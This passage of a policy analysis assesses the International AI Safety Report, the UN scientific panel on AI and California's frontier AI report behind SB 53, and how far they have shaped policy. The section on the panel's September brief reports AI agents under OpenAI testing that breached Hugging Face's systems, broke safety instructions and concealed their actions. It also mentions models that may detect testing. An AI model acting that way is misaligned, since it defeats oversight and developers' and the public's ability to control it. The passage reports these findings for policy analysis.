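Published reactions from the participating governments are favorable, but they are weak evidence that the report meets the three tests. Ministers from the UK and that year's summit host wrote forewords to each of the three reports. The UK government announced the interim report with praise from Andrew Yao and Marietje Schaake, who were both senior advisers on the report. Australia's industry department has published a summary of Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition, but the panel's terms commit its members to promoting the findings in their own countries.

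Nearly all of these governments have stayed, which is a better sign of acceptance. Many of their nominees are officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI, who can take the findings straight to colleagues. For governments like these, the report probably passes all three tests. Britain's position is more awkward because its AI Security Institute shares the secretariat with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal, and listed the interim report among its own products when it was called the UK AI Safety Institute. Bengio says the government agreed to give the writers complete independence, but a suspicious reader could still see the report as a British one with foreign advisers. The UK government (2025) said it would run the secretariat only until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home.

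The United States did not endorse the 2026 edition. American nominees had served on the panel for the two earlier reports, and in July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page still listed one, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. The 2026 edition lists 29 of the original 30 countries, with only the United States missing. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to back the final one. The administration gave no public reason, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

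American officials may have objected to the content, or they may have wanted to avoid any international commitments, since the United States left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The writers might have resolved the first concern with a different draft, but they could have done nothing about the second. Refusing to sign a summit declaration also doesn't reliably show what a government thinks of the science. Both the US and the UK rejected the 2025 Paris summit's declaration, according to Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026), but the UK continued to run the report's secretariat.

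The American withdrawal had little effect on the text because the report's rules did not require any government's consent, whereas an objecting government can hold up an IPCC summary for days. But the report now lacks the support of the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based and whose government could do the most to act on it.

### Developers and sceptics

Bengio excluded companies from the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. He then invited them to submit evidence, because they had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on risk. Fourteen companies reviewed the 2025 edition, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time. Zhipu, the only Chinese developer among the 2025 reviewers, was not among those in 2026.

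The companies can correct technical mistakes, and their conflicts of interest matter less here because they, like governments, can only advise. They have said little in public about what they think of the report. They agreed to review it, so they presumably thought it was worth some staff time, but they may not learn much from it because they already know more about their own models than the writers do.

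The report's contributors include sceptics of catastrophic risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who argue that AI is a "normal technology" whose effects will spread gradually, worked on both full editions, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. That should help the report's credibility with people who share their view, but the public statements of its chair, Yoshua Bengio, work against it. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* in September 2026, he described uncontrolled AI as an unprecedented threat and said that companies had no convincing technical solutions.

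Most readers can't check the 1,451 references in the 2026 edition, so they judge the report by more visible signs. The most visible is that its chair campaigns for action and has the final say on wording. A scientist with strong opinions can still summarise evidence fairly, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent its chair's views.

### Countries that want a different report

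The panel's membership depends on a guest list that the UK drew up in 2023. The rules called for a membership review after every summit, yet no country has joined since. As a result, 164 of the UN's 193 members had no nominee of their own in 2026, although the EU's nominee represents some of them. Research ICT Africa counted 88 countries that signed the New Delhi summit declaration, so at least about two-thirds of them had no nominee of their own.

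Even countries on the panel have limited control over the text. Nearly all of the 2026 edition's 33 writers work at European or North American institutions. But the panel helped shape the scope of the interim report, which gave its members more say than only commenting on a finished draft would have.

Some of the clearest criticism came from two of these countries in the month the 2026 edition was published. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records the launch, at the New Delhi summit, of a network of research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Abhishek Singh, of India's AI Mission, mentioned Bengio's report and said that identifying risks was not enough. He said countries also needed tools to test for them, and most tests were in English, whereas India has 22 official languages. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy,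 wanted safety to include environmental harm and bias, two of the subjects that the 2026 edition had dropped.

Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of a danger that tests in English would miss. In some African languages, the words for a pregnant woman's waters breaking literally mean "thrown away water". An AI health adviser that translates them word for word may not recognise an emergency. This harm doesn't require a frontier model, so a report on emerging risks could reasonably leave it out, but the report could still seem irrelevant to a health ministry in Malawi.

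In May 2026 the network announced its own Global South AI Safety Report. Digital Futures Lab (2026) said in *Issue #32* that the report would study how people in these countries build and use AI, classify the harms specific to them and identify where existing safety frameworks fall short. Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate co-chair the report and hope to publish it before the next summit, planned for Geneva in June 2027 (Swissinfo, *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*, 2026). The organisers also plan to use the findings for "targeted global advocacy". That may make the report more useful to its supporters, but governments that disagree with the advocacy will have a reason to doubt the science.

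Some of the critics have helped with Bengio's report, so people seem willing to contribute to it without regarding it as enough. Digital Futures Lab had reviewed the 2026 edition. India's nominee to the panel, Balaraman Ravindran, heads one of the network's founding institutions and urged the growing number of safety networks to coordinate instead of competing. China's nominee, Zeng Yi, also co-led a separate report for the World Internet Conference, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025), with contributors from Alibaba Cloud and China Telecom.

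In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the Partnership on AI, complains that such efforts have moved "largely in isolation", and counts the Singapore Consensus, an agenda for safety research, among them. That is only partly right. The organisations may work separately, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) shares several contributors with the safety report.

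### Citations and changed decisions

Citations of the report are easy to find. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it alongside the UN panel's first report. DSIT, the UK's technology department, presented the 2025 edition to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The project's website, in a passage reposted as *International AI Safety Report* (2025), describes the report as "already shaping debates and informing evidence-based decisions", but the passage doesn't name any decision the report informed.

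A regulator may cite the report only to defend a rule it had already decided on, such as requiring developers to test their models for cyber risks. The report would have changed the decision if officials had planned no such tests until they read its chapter on cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have published a study showing that the report changed a law, a code of practice or a safety institute's work plan.

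Such a study is difficult because some of the same people worked on the report and on the documents it may have influenced. Bengio chaired the group that drafted the technical risk measures in the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and Schaake chaired another of its groups. If the code resembles the report, its drafters may have used the report, or the same experts may have expressed the same views in both. Similarly, Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) shows that a July 2026 press release for the UN panel, which Bengio co-chairs, described almost the same evidence dilemma.

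Summit texts have the same problem. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from November, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global" and says no single actor can manage them. A British minister wrote much the same in the interim report's foreword, but governments had already acted on that idea when they met at Bletchley before the report existed.

At the New Delhi summit, AI companies agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well the models work in different languages. Usage data could fill some of the evidence gaps that Bengio and colleagues describe. However, Singh linked the commitments to the need to serve countries like India and did not credit them to the report.

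The report is timed for AI summits, which may also explain why it is hard to find decisions it changed. These summits mostly end in voluntary declarations, so the report has fewer binding decisions to affect than the IPCC's assessments do. Bommasani observes that each of the IPCC's six assessments was closely tied to high-level climate policy, and climate negotiators have a treaty to revise.

The best-documented response may be the Global South network, because Singh referred to the report's limits when explaining why the network was needed. This would count as influence under the Harvard project's wide definition. But the shortage of tests in Indian or African languages was a problem regardless of the report, and the network's founders might well have organised without it.

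## How does the UN scientific panel on AI meet the three tests?

When Bengio narrowed his second report to emerging risks, he expected a new United Nations body to cover the wider subject. Governments had agreed in September 2024 to create that body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and settled its terms in August 2025. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

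The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities*. The panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they don't speak for any government. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, which must be relevant to policy but not prescribe it. They can also issue "thematic briefs".

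The panel can't cover military uses of AI. Governments wrote that limit into the draft resolution in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. A foreign ministry that worries mainly about autonomous weapons will therefore need another source of scientific assessments.

### The vote on the members

The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote, but the appointments were more contentious. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies had reviewed them. The United States asked for a recorded vote on the list. In February 2026 the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence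 Panel*. The other 72 members did not vote.

The American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. AP reported three further US objections: the UN should not dictate AI governance, authoritarian governments might influence international bodies that did, and the panel had not been selected transparently. The panel could address only the last of these. Two of its members are American, so the United States was not objecting to a lack of Americans.

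Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, Andrei Neznamov. Ukraine's delegate said that Neznamov had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised a potential conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject Neznamov alone.

### Rules that governments left unwritten

The resolution says very little about how the 40 members should work. It doesn't say who reviews their drafts, how they settle disagreements or what happens when a member has a conflict of interest. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on these matters and adopted a vague text instead.

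That bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel on administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence, and the final text does not create a body like the assembly of governments that sets the IPCC's rules. Both sides' fears were reasonable, because an assessment can be tied too loosely or too closely to governments.

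The panel does have a weaker link to governments through its co-chairs, who can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear members' views. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks that governments set.

Governments also disagreed with UN staff over who should support the panel. Oweke says governments preferred to draw on many UN agencies rather than give the job to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own interests in AI policy. But the office coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

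After the vote, the British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Five months later, in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden complained that it was still unclear whether governments could filter the panel's work, or even whether the panel set its own agenda. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the complaint did not come from hostility to the idea.

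### A report in three months and a brief on one incident

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to the economy, human rights and child safety. Its main findings include the following:

- AI is improving faster than researchers can measure it or governments can govern it.
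- A few companies and countries dominate development. In 2025 the private sector produced 91% of notable AI models, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters.
- AI works badly in most of the world's 7,000 languages. One system translated "intravenous antibiotics" into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, as "intravenous insecticides".
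- The benefits depend on local institutions. AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it saved the sight of some of them because a care network was already there to treat them.
- Governments and companies use more than 40 types of rules and voluntary commitments to govern AI, but they rarely measure whether these work.

The panel also listed questions it couldn't answer, such as whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it helps people who want to make biological weapons.

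The first thematic brief followed on 21 September. It concerned AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) that breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing the agents. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. It concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people can control more capable ones.

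The panel did not estimate how likely a serious loss of control is, or when it might happen. *Thematic Brief on AI Agents*, a web page by the panel, says that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every emerging pattern. The members reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting, as options for governments, but made no recommendations.

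### Salience: five days before Geneva

The panel published its report five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegates could read the executive summary in any of the six official UN languages before they arrived. But five days, including a weekend, left foreign ministries very little time to ask health or labour ministries what the findings meant for them.

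The panel's topics are probably relevant to more governments than those of Bengio's other report. China had asked the panel to treat as a core issue capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and govern AI themselves, and the panel devoted a section to it. The panel also covered languages, the environment and unequal access, much of which Bengio's team had dropped. This breadth leaves less room for depth, so a safety institute that wants to know which dangerous capabilities to test for will learn less from the panel's 58 pages than from Bengio's much longer report on emerging risks.

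Some figures in the July report became outdated within months. The panel cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months, which is about three- to eightfold growth a year. METR's November figure implies tenfold growth a year.

Thematic briefs are meant to fill the gap between annual reports. The incident lasted from May to July, and the first brief appeared only about two months later, as heads of government gathered in New York. Oweke had warned in June that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. The panel released this one as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post corrected versions and keep a list of the earlier ones. This is a sensible compromise for a fast-moving subject, though a minister who reads the first version may never see the corrections.

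### Credibility: whose evidence, and whose disagreement?

The panel warns that AI companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's own claims about AI capabilities rely heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, and that the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this.

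The criticism is fair, though a little too broad. The chart of test scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research group and not a developer. It shows the best score on a test of PhD-level science rising from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On the next page the panel gives several reasons to distrust such scores, including that models may have memorised the answers or may detect that they are being tested. The panel doesn't say how much these problems should change a reader's opinion of the 95% score.

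The September brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and on an investigation by METR. Without the companies' disclosures, the panel would have had little to assess. METR's work gave the panel a check on those disclosures, but the panel has no such check on most of what happens inside AI companies.

Disagreement among the members is harder to find. The panel describes its task as documenting scientific consensus and disagreements, but the July report presents a "broad consensus" and notes only that no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues describe this consensus as smoothed. The panel does report conflicting evidence. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. But readers can't tell how many of the 40 members accepted a given sentence. In Bengio's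 interim report, by contrast, Ciarán Seoighe was able to put his objections in a note.

The brief is more open on one point, acknowledging that some experts find human extinction or marginalisation plausible, that others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. It does not tell diplomats how many experts hold each view or why.

The panel also wrote the July report before consulting widely with outside experts, and describes it as a foundation for that consultation. Bengio's reviewers, by contrast, comment before publication. The report shows small signs of haste. Its disclaimer says that members are in "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous", and it cites articles of the European Court of Human Rights instead of the European Convention. Neither error affects a finding, but a lawyer in a justice ministry would notice the second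 immediately and might trust the rest of the report less.

### Legitimacy: who sits on the panel and who pays?

The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, eight of them in Africa, and the panel says it is balanced by gender. By this measure it is far more representative than the group that wrote Bengio's 2026 report. The list gives members' countries but not their employers, so it doesn't show how many work in their home countries. At least two members are also involved in other reports. Vukosi Marivate co-chairs the planned Global South AI Safety Report, and Balaraman Ravindran is India's nominee to Bengio's other panel.

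Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. Governments from both rich and poor countries had agreed that the panel must be independent of such companies, yet the resolution doesn't exclude their employees. It requires candidates to disclose conflicts of interest and keep the disclosures up to date, but it doesn't require anyone to publish them. Barring company employees, as the Oxford proposal would have done on its main committee, would have made the panel look more independent, though it might have left the panel with less knowledge of how companies build and test their models.

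The July report names the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which a technology entrepreneur's fortune created. It gives no amounts or conditions and doesn't separate money from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues say plainly that this isn't evidence of capture. They find it awkward, though, that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth pay for a panel that warns about concentrated power. (Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received Omidyar money.) Their proposals go well beyond naming donors:

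| Subject | What the July report discloses | What Tucker and colleagues want |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching conclusions | "Broad consensus" | A definition of consensus, and rules for minority views |
| Deliberation | The number of meetings | Summaries of meetings and replies to experts' comments |
| Uncertainty | A list of evidence gaps | Rival views, with standard terms for confidence |
| Members' interests | A pledge not to take instructions from any government or other source | Itemised declarations, a standing committee and rules on stepping aside |
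| Funding | Four names | Amounts and conditions, with contributions pooled or ring-fenced |
| Secretariat | Staff names, and a rule that drafting staff answer to the panel on content | A firewall between the secretariat and the panel's scientific work |

The pledge doesn't address financial interests, the main worry about company employees. A member who owns shares in an AI company can refuse every instruction from the company and still have a financial reason to hope that regulators don't restrict it. To handle such conflicts, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps individual disclosures confidential and has a committee review them.

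In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, published in the British newspaper Byline Times, that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, but they leave readers having to take the members' independence on trust. Published declarations of interest would have reduced that need.

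Tucker and colleagues also dispute the panel's priorities. They argue that the July report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause, without explaining why. They add that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. The report's structure only partly supports their criticism. Two of its eight main findings are mainly about the capabilities and control of advanced systems, while the others cover topics such as inequality, false information and human rights.

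Later events support their case more strongly. In July the panel named the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance as possible subjects for briefs. Its first brief was about loss of control. The panel had said it would respond to pressing issues as they arose, and a breach at a real company was one. But it has published no criteria that would explain to a government waiting for a brief on child safety why it must wait longer.

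Some readers may see the UN's own interests in the text. The panel's members wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, "may help" countries pool resources, and they called a UN-based forum for governments, scientists and developers "one promising option". The wording is cautious but close to advice, which the panel isn't supposed to give, and an American official who already thinks the UN is overreaching would probably take it as confirmation. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* raises a different objection, that countries with their own data centres may still depend on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models.

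### Is the model responsible, or the company?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to how the panel defines AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that pursues "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also omits the phrase but keeps the statement that people design such systems to operate with some autonomy. The panel describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither designers nor objectives.

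Salvaggio, a researcher at Cambridge, thinks this affects policy. Officials who read that chatbots "developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, may ask how to repair the chatbots, while those who read that companies trained chatbots in ways that rewarded flattery and then released them may ask who should pay for the damage.

The complaint is fair about the definition but too harsh on the whole report. The panel also wrote that private firms make many decisions about safeguards and release internally, and Salvaggio quotes its statement that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

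The September brief revived the argument. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) say the panel treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical problem with the model. In their view, the system did what its developers had built it to do. They would rather base the case for action on existing liability law, which they consider reason enough, than on catastrophic risks that scientists dispute.

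The panel had said in the brief that words such as "goal" and "cheat" were shorthand for observable behaviour that follows from companies' choices. This answers part of Salvaggio's objection, whether or not the panel had it in mind. Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel didn't keep to this usage, since it also wrote that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit other agents.

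Both explanations can be true, since a careless company can also use training methods that produce agents that break instructions. The panel acknowledged the carelessness in its press release, saying that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The technical question also matters for liability, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care needs to know which precautions would have worked. The panel discussed liability but stressed the difficulties, such as proving causation and covering losses too large for one company. Critics could reasonably have wanted more on how to solve these difficulties.

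The panel does not appear to have answered any of these critics directly. In its September press release, it answered one question from July by stating that the secretariat doesn't direct the scientific work and that the UN neither reviews nor approves the findings. The release does not resolve the questions about the funding, the members' interests or the meaning of "broad consensus".

### What governments have done with the findings

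In Geneva, panel members presented their results to the governments. Sonia Livingstone, the British member, told a session on accountability that in 11 countries of the Global South, up to one child per classroom reported that someone had used AI to make sexually explicit fake images of them (Johnson, 2026, *When AI hurts people, who’s to blame?*). This gave officials a concrete harm to consider when they might otherwise have discussed accountability in the abstract.

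But a delegate who found the report relevant, sound and fair would still have had no decision to vote on at the meeting. Under the resolution, the annual dialogue consists of speeches, a presentation of the panel's report and thematic discussions, after which its co-chairs write a summary.

The brief reached a different audience. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after its release. On 3 October Lebanon's human rights commission published *When AI Agents Cross the Line* (2026), which treats the brief as a warning about human rights as well as human control. This may count as influence under the Harvard project's wide definition, because a body with no obvious stake in an American company's security tests took up the issue and framed it in its own terms. The article is not a change in Lebanese policy, though.

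By early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a government changing a law, budget or negotiating position because of the panel's work. Five months is too short to conclude much from that, especially since the panel calls its first report preliminary.

The panel plans to publish its first full report in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027, when governments will have more to decide. The dialogue's co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. If the negotiators adopt a priority they had not considered before the panel raised it, that would be much better evidence of influence than a citation. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel continues, so the panel's members will be writing for the governments that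 control its future.

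## Did California's commissioned report on frontier AI shape its law?

California's legislators already had a bill before them when their state's report on advanced AI came out, whereas delegates who read the UN panel's first report in Geneva had nothing to vote on. The governor, who could veto the bill, had commissioned the report. He signed the bill, and both he and the legislator who wrote it credited the report. But legislators had already cut the bill's only requirement for independent audits, and several of the ideas that remained in the bill were older than the report.

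### A veto, a report and a second bill

In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on AI models that cost over $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire independent auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

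Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether people would use a model in high-risk settings. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

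According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Newsom announced with the veto that Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford AI researcher, and others would help develop such an analysis. Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley.

Wiener introduced his next bill, SB 53, before the group had published anything. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) give the dates of the votes:

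| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| 18 March | The expert group publishes a draft report |
| 28 May | The Senate passes an early version of SB 53 |
| 17 June | The group publishes its final report |
| 9 July | Wiener announces amendments that greatly expand the bill |
| 5 September | Legislators narrow the bill |
| 12–13 September | The Assembly passes it, and the Senate accepts the changes by 29 votes to 8 |
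| 29 September | Newsom signs it |

The final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill. It offered eight principles and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies know the most about their own models, so the state should draw on that knowledge while making sure outsiders can check it.

### What legislators kept and what they cut

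| Subject | The group's advice | SB 53 as signed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies should disclose their safety, security and testing practices, their data sources and how people use their models | Large developers must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but need not disclose data sources or usage | Partly enacted |
| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers even if nobody has broken a law | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks, but not contractors | Enacted narrowly |
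| Incident reporting | Require reports from developers, invite them from users, and start with a narrow definition | Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Enacted |
| Outside evaluation | Protect independent researchers who test models, and verify companies' claims | Companies must describe how they use outside evaluators, but need not use any | Mostly dropped |
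| Which companies to cover | Avoid tests of company size, don't rely on computing power alone, and be ready to change the measure | Covers developers that use over 10²⁶ calculations, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million; a state department recommends updates | Partly followed |

The bill came closest to the group's advice in July. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out in *SB 53* (2025), their analysis for a hearing on 16 July, that the bill still lacked audits, which they considered a key element of the report. Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits of large developers from 2030, which would give the young auditing industry time to grow.

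Legislators removed the audits in September. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) attributes this and other cuts to opponents' concerns, which legislators were trying to address. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. Contractors lost their whistleblower protection, so a tester from an outside firm who finds a dangerous flaw can't rely on this law for protection. Even the July version did not include the legal protection for independent researchers that Bommasani and colleagues had recommended.

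Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access outside testers had, whether the developer paid them and whether they were free to speak. The July bill would have required nearly the same details. The final law requires developers to report only the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. A company could therefore mention an outside test without revealing that the testers had only two days and could not publish their results.

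The final law also narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. The July bill would have given a developer 15 days to report the theft of a model that could help make a biological weapon. The final law counts a theft as an incident only if it results in death or injury, so the state might hear of it too late to prevent the harm. Bommasani and colleagues had advised starting with a narrow definition, so legislators could say they were following the report. But the group also valued systems that collect reports of near misses, and a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone is close to a near miss.

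### A report that both sides could quote

The question was timely and specific. Newsom had explained his objections to the last bill, and the final report appeared after the Senate had voted on SB 53 but before the Assembly had, when legislators could still use it. The group covered only advanced AI, leaving out jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. This narrow scope might have lost a global assessment some readers, but it suited a legislature with a bill on catastrophic risk.

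The group didn't quite deliver what Newsom had asked for, though. It reported that experts disagreed on whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, with some evidence for each view. It drew lessons from the history of tobacco, energy and the internet instead of forecasting a trajectory, and described rules that would produce better evidence. Legislators could probably use these recommendations more easily than a forecast, because they could write a recommended disclosure requirement into a bill.

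The authors' standing helped the report's credibility, as did its 24 named reviewers. The reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree strongly about catastrophic risk. The group updated the draft with new evidence of danger, much of it from AI companies. For example, Anthropic added safeguards to a model in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. A company has little commercial reason to exaggerate such a problem, but outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's judgement. The group gave this as one of its arguments for independent testing.

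Bommasani and colleagues also relied on the International AI Safety Report for their account of capabilities and risks, and the Assembly committee quoted its passage on the evidence dilemma. This is one of the more traceable routes from that report to a law, although it doesn't show that any clause would have been different without the report. Bommasani also helped write the International AI Safety Report, so here too the overlap in people makes the report's influence harder to judge.

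The choice of leaders gave people a reason to doubt the group's fairness. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had vocally opposed SB 1047 and that her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million. Supporters of the vetoed bill might have expected her group to recommend leaving companies alone. But MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes the draft's principles as surprisingly close to those of the vetoed bill, and Wiener praised the draft. A report is easier for the other side to accept when it goes against its leader's supposed interests.

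The group also invited public comments on the draft and received more than 60. Universities, companies and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. The final report lists both the changes the group made and the criticisms it disagreed with, which is more than the UN panel has done. But it doesn't attribute the comments, so readers can't check whether companies got more of what they asked for than anyone else.

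Both sides then used the report in the legislature. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, told the Assembly committee that the bill put "trust but verify" into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, which opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, quoted the group's warning against judging developers by company size. The committee had cited the group's doubts about computing power to justify adding a revenue test in July. All of them treated the report as an authority, which is some evidence of its credibility and legitimacy, though lobbyists can quote a report without believing it.

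### What the governor and the senator said

In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) called the report a "roadmap" for regulating advanced AI and said that the law built on it. Wiener told the Assembly committee in July that the bill drew on the report's recommendations. The text of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025), also names the report in its findings.

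These statements prove that both men wanted people to connect the law with the report, but not that the law would have been different without it. Newsom had commissioned the report and could take credit for it. Wiener needed Newsom's signature after the governor had vetoed his last bill, and citing Newsom's own experts was an obvious way to get it. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the group's leaders said only that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

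The bill's successive drafts are better evidence. Legislators copied several of the group's principles into the July bill's findings almost word for word. One principle in the report names whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key instruments for transparency, but the bill's version leaves out third-party evaluations. The close wording shows that the drafters used the report and chose what to take from it. The committee's staff then used other passages from the report to argue for audits, and Wiener agreed to add them. The report therefore changed the text of the bill, although the audits were later dropped.

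### Would California have passed the law anyway?

Wiener had been working on the subject for more than a year. SB 1047 already included safety protocols, whistleblower protection, outside audits and a plan for a public computing cluster for researchers, so the report couldn't have been their original source. But SB 53 was a much smaller bill until July, when its title was still about whistleblowers and the computing cluster. Wiener announced the main disclosure rules three weeks after the final report. He may have learned something from it, or he may have waited until the governor's experts had made his own ideas safe to propose again. Even the second would count as influence under the Harvard project's wide definition, because the report would have changed which options legislators could seriously consider.

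New York is a rough comparison. By July 2025 its legislature had passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, with safety frameworks, incident reporting and higher penalties, but without commissioning a comparable report. This suggests that California might well have adopted much of SB 53 without its report. The Assembly committee noted that New York's bill lacked SB 53's transparency report for each released model and its internal channel for employees' reports, and traced both provisions to the group's recommendations. If that is right, the report's distinctive contribution was fairly small. But New York's legislators could have read the draft of California's report in March, so the two states are not fully independent cases.

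Industry's position could also explain the result. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that the earlier bill had become the main target of Silicon Valley lobbyists. SB 53 required much less, and Anthropic said the bill formalised what the company and many other leading developers already did. Anthropic had also published its own proposal for transparency rules on 7 July, which the committee cited when it chose the first revenue threshold, $100 million. Several trade groups still opposed the bill in September, but a law that requires companies to continue existing practices meets less resistance than one that could block a release. Industry's position explains better than the report does why legislators kept disclosure and dropped audits, because Bommasani and colleagues had called outside assessment "essential".

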